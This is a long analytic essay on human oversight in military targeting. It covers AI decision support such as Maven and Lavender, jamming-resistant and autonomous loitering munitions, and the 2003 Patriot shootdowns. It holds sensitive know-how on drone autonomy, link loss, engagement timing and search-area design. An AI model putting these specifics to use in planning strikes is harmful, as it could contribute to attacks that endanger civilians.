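Claude supplied the language features in Maven when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Defense One describes Claude as an advanced interface that helps other parts of the system work together and doesn't recommend targets directly. Its role is therefore smaller than some headlines implied, but it may still matter. If an officer asks for a summary of forty reports on the compound, the model has to leave things out. If it omits a two-year-old report that families live in the east wing, the officer has less reason to doubt the target, even though the model didn't recommend it. Links to every report would help if the officer had time to open them.

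### How long an approver has

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

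A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person had to approve 1,000 targets in that time without a break, each would get 86 seconds. Ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each. Some armies hope to go faster:

| Pace | Time per target, one person | Time per target, ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as in the Iran war | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 3,000 targets a day, one European general's aim | 29 seconds | 5 minutes |
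| 1,000 decisions an hour, a US Army aim | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

The European general quoted by RUSI was talking about identifying targets, many of which an approver might reject. Probasco explains that the American aim also counts decisions to dismiss a target, which can be quick when the mistake is obvious. At the American pace, each member of the 20-person cell from the exercises would still have only 72 seconds per decision, even if they all did nothing else.

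None of these figures measures how much scrutiny a target received in total. Staff had prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war, and RUSI attributes the pace of the campaign to decades of collected data. A bunker struck in the first hour might have gone through vetting, validation and legal review over several years. The commander could also have approved hundreds of targets as a list before the first aircraft took off. Spending 86 seconds on a target may be reasonable if the approver is only confirming that nothing has changed, but it is very little time for someone seeing the evidence for the first time.

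Earlier review of a target helps only if the facts haven't changed. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target folder with new imagery, checking 1,000 folders would take 500 hours. Working without a break, 20 analysts would need 25 hours, longer than the first day of the war, while 200 could finish in two and a half. A force that uses software to shrink its staff may therefore have too few people to recheck its targets when a crisis begins. It could start rechecking earlier, or have software look for changes and send analysts the folders that need attention. The second option is promising, though an analyst should still check a sample of the folders in which the software found no change.

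### The reporting on Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. Lavender, which Abraham wrote about in April 2024, rates how likely individuals are to be militants.

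Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the military had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system about 90% accurate and then allowed officers to adopt its lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the military permitted attacks on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each militant targeted.

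If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. Nobody has shown that the military attacked everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of deaths. Checking that a target is male would reveal the error if the target were a woman using a militant's telephone, but not if he were the militant's brother or another man with the same name. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

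The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. According to the military, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and Israeli orders, and officers assess proportionality for every strike.

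The two accounts are partly compatible. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they say people did under pressure, and staff do not always follow rules. The allegations are hard to dismiss because six people with direct experience made them, but those people were anonymous and may have seen only part of the operation. The military has not published the system's logs, which could settle much of the dispute by showing how long each officer had a file open, which sources the officer consulted and how often anyone rejected a name.

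Lavender's reported error rate should not be applied to Maven, because the two systems do different things. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military system often doesn't carry over to another. Recognising a tank from its shape, as Maven does, is easier to check than inferring from someone's contacts and movements that he belongs to an armed group, as Lavender does. An approver can look at a picture of the tank but has almost nothing to check a rating of 85 out of 100 against.

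### Who decides what the commander sees

People who worry about targeting software often say that judgment is lost before the approver is involved. Suppose the launcher's shelter stands near a row of houses and an officer sees three ways to attack it, ranked by speed. The officer may compare them carefully and choose the best, but the list omits a fourth option, waiting until the launcher drives out of town. Whoever chose the ranking criteria has already favoured a quick attack. CSIS's example criteria are time, distance and fuel. They don't include expected harm to civilians, although the collateral damage estimate should account for it before approval.

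Commanders have always depended on other people to choose what they see. In 2003 a general couldn't read the evidence on every target, and a tired major preparing the briefing could leave out the best option. Software should be compared with commanders who relied on staff in this way, not with one who knows everything. It can also give commanders more options, for example by finding a distant aircraft with a smaller bomb that nobody in the room had thought of.

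The software still differs from the major in two ways. A commander can ask the major why an option is missing, and another officer may disagree in the meeting. A badly chosen criterion in shared software can also affect every target at every headquarters that uses it, while the major's mistake affects the targets that the major handles. Designers can reduce both problems by letting officers change the criteria, see what the software excluded and always choose "wait" or "do not attack".

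Others claim that software frees people to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. By those figures, an analyst who worked on one target for an hour would spend 58 minutes collecting information and less than two minutes thinking about it. If software cut the collection to six minutes, the analyst could think about the target for 54 minutes, thirty times as long as before, or process seven targets in the hour and still give each one the same two minutes of thought.

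Software makes both possible, and the commander chooses between them. The public evidence suggests that armed forces have mostly chosen volume, since they advertise smaller staffs and more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these systems may bring pressure to cut time and people further, and that officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it. Defense One argues from the Minab strike that Maven let planners move faster than they could validate targets. One strike is weak evidence for that, because a neglected database can mislead a slow staff too, although a slower staff would have had more time to discover the error.

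In a long campaign, a commander could set a minimum review time for targets near civilians and keep to it even when the queue is long. This would reduce the number of attacks on some days, but it would ensure that people spent some of the time the software saves on judgment, as its supporters say they want.

### When software takes the initiative

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can plan steps, carry them out, check the results and continue until it reaches a goal. Ordinary recognition software marks the trucks in a picture, while an agent told to find a launcher might redirect a drone, search old reports, decide which of two conflicting sensors to trust and tell the officer where the launcher probably is.

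Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this takes two kinds of work away from people: deciding what to do next and deciding what the evidence means. For example, a radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracks one at 38. An agent might conclude that they are the same vehicle and that the difference comes from delay and viewing angle. It could well be right, but if there are two vehicles and one is a bus, the officer will see a single truck on the map and won't know that the sensor readings disagreed.

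Agents also set themselves smaller goals and remember which sources proved useful before. A person who approves the result hasn't judged the choices that produced it. Davidovic concludes that nobody can justify using such agents to combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake, at least for the foreseeable future.

That conclusion is too broad if it covers every use of an agent. An agent that searches for reasons to doubt a target, such as signs that a building has become a clinic, could improve a person's judgment even if the person didn't direct each search. If it misses such a sign, the officer is no worse off than without it, so long as nobody treats the lack of a warning as proof that the target is sound. The argument is much stronger for agents that build the case for an attack. At a minimum, these should show the officer which conflicts they resolved and which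 evidence they set aside. Reading that record would take time, so agents would lose much of the speed that makes them attractive.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people command groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

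Other developers are removing steps after the approval. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that Palantir's platform can connect a sensor to a weapon once an operator approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. A company representative described the software sending a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Palantir's British defence head said that a person remains in the loop and that each military can decide how much to automate within the law.

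In the aircraft example, two people still have a chance to stop the attack. The pilot may see something the first person couldn't, although a pilot who receives a finished solution may be less inclined to look. If approval triggers a ground launcher directly, the decision to attack is also the last check before firing, and nobody else can object if, for example, a bus has just stopped beside the target. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because an operator selected the target.

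A connection like this could save lives when troops are under fire and every minute matters. There is less reason to use it for a planned attack on a building, which can't move. A force that does use it this way should either keep a second person who can see the target and cancel the launch, or require the approver to look at a current picture of the target before the launch button works.

### How European militaries organise the work

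European armed forces want the same speed, and several use Maven through NATO or plan their own systems. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its services. Rozouvan says some European militaries are further ahead than others in automatically linking sensors to weapons. RUSI argues that the technology has received too much attention compared with the organisation around it. It recommends that European forces change how they delegate authority and train commanders, and that allies align their procedures so that two countries don't attack the same target by mistake.

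Much of the difference from American practice comes from working in coalitions. In the United States, a regional commander approves the no-strike list. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) gives the alliance's governing council, on which every member sits, the power to designate protected places. Germany attached a reservation noting that the council may protect a place for political reasons, so attacking it isn't always illegal. Software that sorted the list only into "lawful" and "unlawful" would not show whether a place was protected for legal or political reasons, and an officer seeking permission to attack might ask a lawyer about a decision that belongs to governments.

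In its reservation about the last check, Italy says crews must obtain positive identification during the mission only for dynamic targets. For a planned target, the earlier identification would have to remain reliable until the attack. Relying on it is reasonable for a bridge but risky for a building whose use can change. Coalition members that read the rule differently need to resolve the difference before they share a target list.

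European governments have also kept a national veto in coalition campaigns. An officer known as a red card holder sits in the operations centre and can refuse a target on behalf of the country whose aircraft would attack it. This adds a check that a purely American strike doesn't have. The Netherlands had such an officer when its F-16 bombed the factory in Hawija, but the Dutch relied heavily on American intelligence about the site. Connecting the allies' software could help if the red card holder received the full target folder with each request and had enough time to question it.

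## Attacks that a drone or missile completes on its own

A red card holder can veto an attack only while someone can still call off the weapon. After that, the weapon follows the last instructions it received. Artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell after firing it. With drones, the point at which a crew can no longer call off the attack varies much more. One pilot may be able to swerve away a few metres from the target, while another may lose contact two kilometres out. A crew may also launch a drone without knowing which vehicle it will attack.

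Many of these drones are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before they dive on a target and explode. Armed forces use them and similar weapons in four ways, with the software doing more in each:

| Arrangement | Last time a person can choose or change the target | Last chance to abort | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers by live video | Just before impact | Just before impact | Very little, while the link works |
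| A drone holds a target that its pilot locked | At the lock, or later if the link survives | When the link fails | The target can disappear from view, and people can arrive beside it |
| A munition finds a target and requests permission | When the operator answers, or later if the link survives | When the link fails | The same things as after a pilot's lock |
| A munition searches an area and attacks whatever matches | Before launch, or while any link still works | Before launch, or while any link still works | Which object it attacks, where and when, and who is nearby |

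### A live picture until impact

The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles that show video from its camera. If a bus pulls in beside the target truck two seconds before impact, the pilot can try to steer away. Russia made about two million of these drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

The pilot loses that option if the radio link fails. Jammers flood the frequencies that carry the video and the controls, and hills can block the signal too. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that the drone trails behind it, which leaves no radio signal to jam. By September 2026, 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using were cable drones, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia has meanwhile given some of its long-range attack drones cameras and mesh radio,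 in which drones relay one another's signals, according to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026). Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to give up control of the last seconds, but a long cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly for as long.

Pilots who control a drone through a live picture can spare civilians, but some use that control to kill them. Russian pilots have hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a UN inquiry concluded that these tactics in southern Ukraine amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Vitalii Poberezhnyi, who has documented such attacks along the Dnipro River, points out in *The human safari* (2026) that casualties are rising even though the operator sees everything.

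### Locking a target before the link fails

The most common response to jamming in Ukraine is to let software fly the end of the attack. The pilot flies the drone close to the target, places a cursor over the target and locks onto it. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, whether or not the pilot is still connected.

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module called Underdog that lets other makers' drones complete an attack on their own. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test in which a pilot locked on to a moving car and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived almost to the windscreen before he took over again and turned it away. A pilot can therefore still abort after locking on, as long as the link to the drone works.

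In an attack on the occupied village of Borysivka, jamming defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator then found the building on the video, checked it against a map and released a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Bumblebee lost contact on the way down but still hit the building. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

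Early Underdog modules could complete an attack on their own from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers those distances in 14 and 72 seconds. The longer range lets the pilot lock the target before the drone reaches the jammers around it. But if the link fails right after the lock, nobody can stop the attack during its last 72 seconds, rather than its last 14. In 72 seconds a person can walk 100 metres, and a bus at 50 km/h can travel a kilometre.

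A drone can also lose contact with its pilot without being jammed. The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses at medium range, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can break that connection. The pilot may then be unable to abort the attack in the final dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this loss of connection in an August 2026 interview, which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN covered in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said that all the systems now on the battlefield still keep a human in the loop to a large degree.

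*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian article from June, also reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. According to Just Security, operators likewise mostly flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, though those versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link.

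Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. To hit ten targets, a unit would need about 67 drones at a 15% success rate but only about 13 at 75%, and the number that miss or fail to arrive would fall from 57 to three. People who live near the front have reason to prefer the higher rate, because fewer drones would come down off target.

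### Whether the drone still attacks what the pilot chose

Supporters of these systems argue that final guidance merely carries out a human choice. In their view, the pilot decides to destroy a truck, and the software only deals with the wind, the jamming and the truck's attempts to get away. By this argument, a drone locked onto the truck is better than a shell, which lands where the gunner aimed even if the truck has left.

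Unlike a shell, a drone can switch to another vehicle after its pilot has chosen a truck to attack. The software records how the truck looked on the screen, but not why the pilot chose it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, follows contrast and movement and doesn't classify what it is chasing. If the truck drives under a bridge and a bus comes out on the other side, such a drone could follow the bus. Software that recognises vehicle types might reject the bus, but it could still follow another truck of the same model. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025 alone.

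The public evidence doesn't show how often this happens. In the Underdog test, the drone had to follow one slow car in daylight, with no traffic, parked cars or trees in the way. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by skilled people. Bondar's estimate implies that 20–30% of attacks fail, but it doesn't separate drones that hit empty ground from drones that hit the wrong car.

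The supporters are right as long as the software tracks the object without a break. If it loses the truck and then finds a truck that may not be the same one, it has made a new selection, as with the scattered tanks. A break in tracking matters less for a bunker, which will still be there afterwards, than for a truck on a busy road, which may have moved. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive similarly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and engage a target that no operator had chosen.

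Even perfect tracking only keeps the drone on the same target, and does not detect a family walking up to the truck. A pilot who locks a target therefore has to judge what could happen in the next 14 or 72 seconds as well as what the picture shows now. That is much easier with an abandoned warehouse than with a truck driving towards a market.

### Munitions that find a target and ask

Anduril's chief executive described the Altius in 2023 as a munition whose software searches for targets while the operator makes the final decision. The operator decides after the munition has found something, and so can judge a particular object in particular surroundings, which is an advantage over approving a search in advance. Once the operator approves the attack, though, the munition is like a drone that has locked onto its target, and the operator can abort only if the link still works.

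How well an operator can judge a target depends heavily on when the drone asks for approval to attack. A Ukrainian report from October 2026, Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов*, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it, even when the person watching may not see it. An operator who approves an attack at that distance is relying on the software to have identified the target correctly. If the drone flew closer before asking, the operator could look at the target, but jammers tend to be near valuable targets and might block the request. A sensible design would have the drone ask early for permission to approach, ask again for permission to strike, and treat no reply as a refusal.

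Some Ukrainian drone makers say they leave the decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that the operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. He also said that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are under camouflage. People still have to find the targets that the software misses, so Ukrainian units have a military reason as well as a moral one to keep operators involved.

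### Munitions that search and attack

Israel's Harpy finds and attacks targets on its own with fairly simple technology. A crew launches it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours, searching for signals from air-defence radars and diving on any radar it finds. Radar crews often switch off to avoid attack, so the Harpy has to wait until they switch on again. The launch crew chooses the area and the kind of radar, but not the particular radar or the moment of attack.

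That delegation is easier to defend than most because the target description is narrow. In an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn wrote that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but AI might mistake the child for a soldier. But a radar signal doesn't show who lives next to the radar. In nine hours a mobile radar can move from a hilltop into a town, where nobody will have considered whether to attack it.

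Nobody has established that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, hunted people, though it became famous as the first "killer robot" to do so. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described a battle near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of Libya's UN-backed government pursued retreating fighters and their convoys. According to the panel, the government forces used uncrewed aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find".

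Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, but said that it flew itself only as far as the target area and that operators then decided on each strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Demir also denied an autonomous attack but acknowledged that the technology was possible.

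The panel's wording doesn't establish whether a drone found its own targets. A drone that holds a locked target can also attack without a data connection, so only the word "find" clearly indicates a search. The panel didn't say outright that a drone acting alone had killed anyone, and the same battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles. Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied autonomous targeting, while Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. Kallenborn also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so only its settings or a log of its commands could show which mode it was in.

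The evidence is better for Russia's V2U drone, which was first used in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A pilot could also control it through the mobile phone network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November had no external communications. After launch, nobody can choose a target for one of these later drones, redirect it or abort its attack.

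The best-known V2U attack came before that change. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, where vehicles stood outside a parcel office and people were at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle before they dived. CSIS takes this as evidence that they selected their targets autonomously and as a group. That may be right, but a person could have redirected them if they had modems like the ones intercepted that summer. Long War Journal adds that if the software did choose the targets, it either couldn't tell civilian vehicles from military ones or was set to attack both, since troops on each side use civilian cars. If it was set to attack both, the people who wrote the target description would already have made the worst decision before launch.

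A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a stronger case. Russian crews programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported these findings from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Bondar told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

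Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists several independent pieces of evidence: no antennas in the wreckage, no radio signals from any of the half-dozen drones in the group, and an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer whose code showed which kinds of target it could recognise. Almost all of this came from Ukrainian officials. The newspaper photographed the computers from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people, and Nvidia confirmed what those computers were.

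The software failed to steer the drone around a building; it doesn't seem to have mistaken a person for a propane tank. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, or seen the people nearby and turned away, so removing the pilot probably made the attack more dangerous. But people had already chosen to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and a better autopilot would only have made the drone more likely to reach the tanks.

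### How jamming moves the choice

If jamming starts after a pilot has locked onto the target, the pilot loses only the chance to abort. If it starts before the pilot can see the target, the unit has to abandon the attack or let software choose an object in an area that people selected.

Some Ukrainian developers are preparing for the second possibility. In September 2026, UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quoted an expert who described an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target itself even if it loses contact. The expert thought it too early for full autonomy, because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. According to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, the country has also tested drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza wrote in August that nobody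 had reported deaths from those attacks.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in lorries and says it hit 41 aircraft at air bases. Operators selected targets on their screens, according to Just Security. Ukraine says that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along planned routes and their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. For those drones, the last human decision may have been to attack a group of aircraft on a particular airfield rather than one bomber. The risk of hitting the wrong target was still low, because parked bombers are large, distinctive and stationary, and few civilians walk among them. The same software would be far more dangerous if it were set to attack vehicles on a public road.

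### Planning for a link that may fail

A crew that expects to lose contact with a drone should plan the attack as though contact were already lost. The most effective precaution is to choose a place and time where few civilians will be in the drone's path. The Red Cross said in 2021 that forces mostly used autonomous weapons in restricted areas without civilians, for limited periods and under close supervision, but the attack on Zaporizhzhia met none of those conditions.

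Shortening the search also reduces the risk quickly. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, twice an hour on average, the chance that none arrives in *t* hours is e^(−2*t*). That is about 72% for a ten-minute search, 14% for an hour and practically zero for nine hours. The time should be counted from launch, because a drone may arrive late. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that, according to its maker, can either return home when it meets jamming or fly on until satellite navigation works again. If it flies on, the crew's information about the area gets older. Navigation error also grows with distance. An error of 1% over 200 kilometres puts the drone two kilometres from where it should be, so the search area needs an empty margin at least that wide.

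Crews should also require the weapon to break off if it loses the target. If it also broke off whenever it lost the link, the enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer. A drone that still has the chosen truck in view can continue through the jamming. If smoke or a bridge hides the truck and the software can't reliably find the same one again, the drone should break off. The enemy will exploit this rule with smoke and nets, and some launchers will escape. With cheap drones such as the first Molniyas, which cost about $300 each, a force can often afford to try again.

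The crew has to decide before launch whether a drone that doesn't complete its attack should fly home, disarm itself or come down in a chosen field, because a drone that runs out of battery will leave live explosives wherever it lands.

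## Supervising defensive weapons that fire within seconds

A missile may reach a ship less than a minute after the radar first detects it, so the crew can't wait to respond. For decades, armed forces have therefore automated much of air defence. Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for whatever gets past the missiles. People supervise these systems mainly by choosing an operating mode, entering rules about what counts as a threat, and stopping the system when it makes a mistake.

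### Modes, rules and orders

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Aegis crews can choose among several levels of automation. At the lowest, people order each step of an attack. At the highest, Aegis launches missiles at any object on radar that meets rules the crew has entered. A rule might cover anything faster than 600 metres a second that is heading for the ship and doesn't identify itself as friendly. Phalanx can search for objects, use their speed and course to identify threats to the ship, and fire, so its crew mainly decides when to switch it to automatic.

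Many such rules rely on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken.

Commanders also limit fire through standing orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, including unknown aircraft. A commander can set "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aircraft at the same time.

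A commander can halt an attack in progress by ordering "cease fire", which stops new shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. In an emergency, the commander can order "hold fire", which also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if possible.

### How many seconds are left for a person

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, roughly where one skimming the waves comes over the horizon. At 300 metres a second it arrives in about 83 seconds, and at 900 in about 28. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Assume the system needs 10 seconds to detect and classify the missile, and an interceptor must meet it at least 5 km from the ship. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second takes 5 seconds to travel that far. That leaves a person 20,000/*v* − 15 seconds to decide, where *v* is the missile's speed in metres a second.

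| Attack | Time until impact | Time left for a person | Realistic human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 52 seconds | Approve the shot |
| Ten missiles at 300 m/s, arriving together | 83 seconds | 5 seconds for each | Watch and veto |
| One missile at 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 7 seconds | Watch and veto |
| One missile at 1,500 m/s | 17 seconds | None | Choose the settings in advance |

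An officer who needs 20 seconds to check a track against a second source can approve shots at missiles slower than about 570 metres a second. Against faster missiles, the officer can only watch and veto. Five seconds may be enough for a veto, but only if the officer is already watching and has some reason to think the track is wrong. Above about 1,330 metres a second, there is no time even for a veto, and people exercise judgment only through the weapon's settings.

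A crew that wants time for a second shot has to decide sooner. Against the slower missile, it could fire, take five seconds to see whether the interceptor hit, and fire again if it missed, provided it made the first decision within 39 seconds. Against the missile at 900 metres a second, it would have had to launch the first interceptor before the radar detected the missile, so it must fire two at once or rely on the gun.

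Better sensors can restore some of this time. If an aircraft overhead detects the faster missile 9 km farther out, the crew gains 10 seconds, which more than doubles its time to think. A navy that says it has no time for human approval may therefore be able to buy earlier warning instead of automating the decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be at risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning military jets. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles were too fast for semi-automatic operation, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished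 1992 paper.

Patriot worked well against ballistic missiles, its main targets, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The board estimated that Patriot radars may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a system that made only one fatal mistake per million observations would be expected to make two in two million.

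The first mistake came shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because developers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

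Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. The cockpit didn't display the fault, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A "weapons hold" order might not have prevented the shot either, because it still allows firing in self-defence.

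The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had delayed, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. The difference matters for judging the crew, who could have waited and looked again if they had a minute but could have done little except believe the screen if they had ten seconds.

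Commanders responded by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people another chance to check the target. In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing (2024)*, an article on software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

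The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that he wanted to prepare to fire but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Because of the safeguard, the order to get ready worked as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 near where the missile should have been, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

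The Washington Post (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference between neighbouring radars may have created the track, in which case checking with neighbouring batteries would tend to confirm it.

In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but killed no one.

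### Who was to blame, and what changed

US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed those rules among the contributory factors. Both findings can be right, because the crew may have correctly followed rules that were flawed.

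In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had taught them. The Army's investigators also criticised that teaching for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment, and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation.

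The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, immediately withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That protected pilots, but a crew often can't get permission from another headquarters before a ballistic missile lands, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

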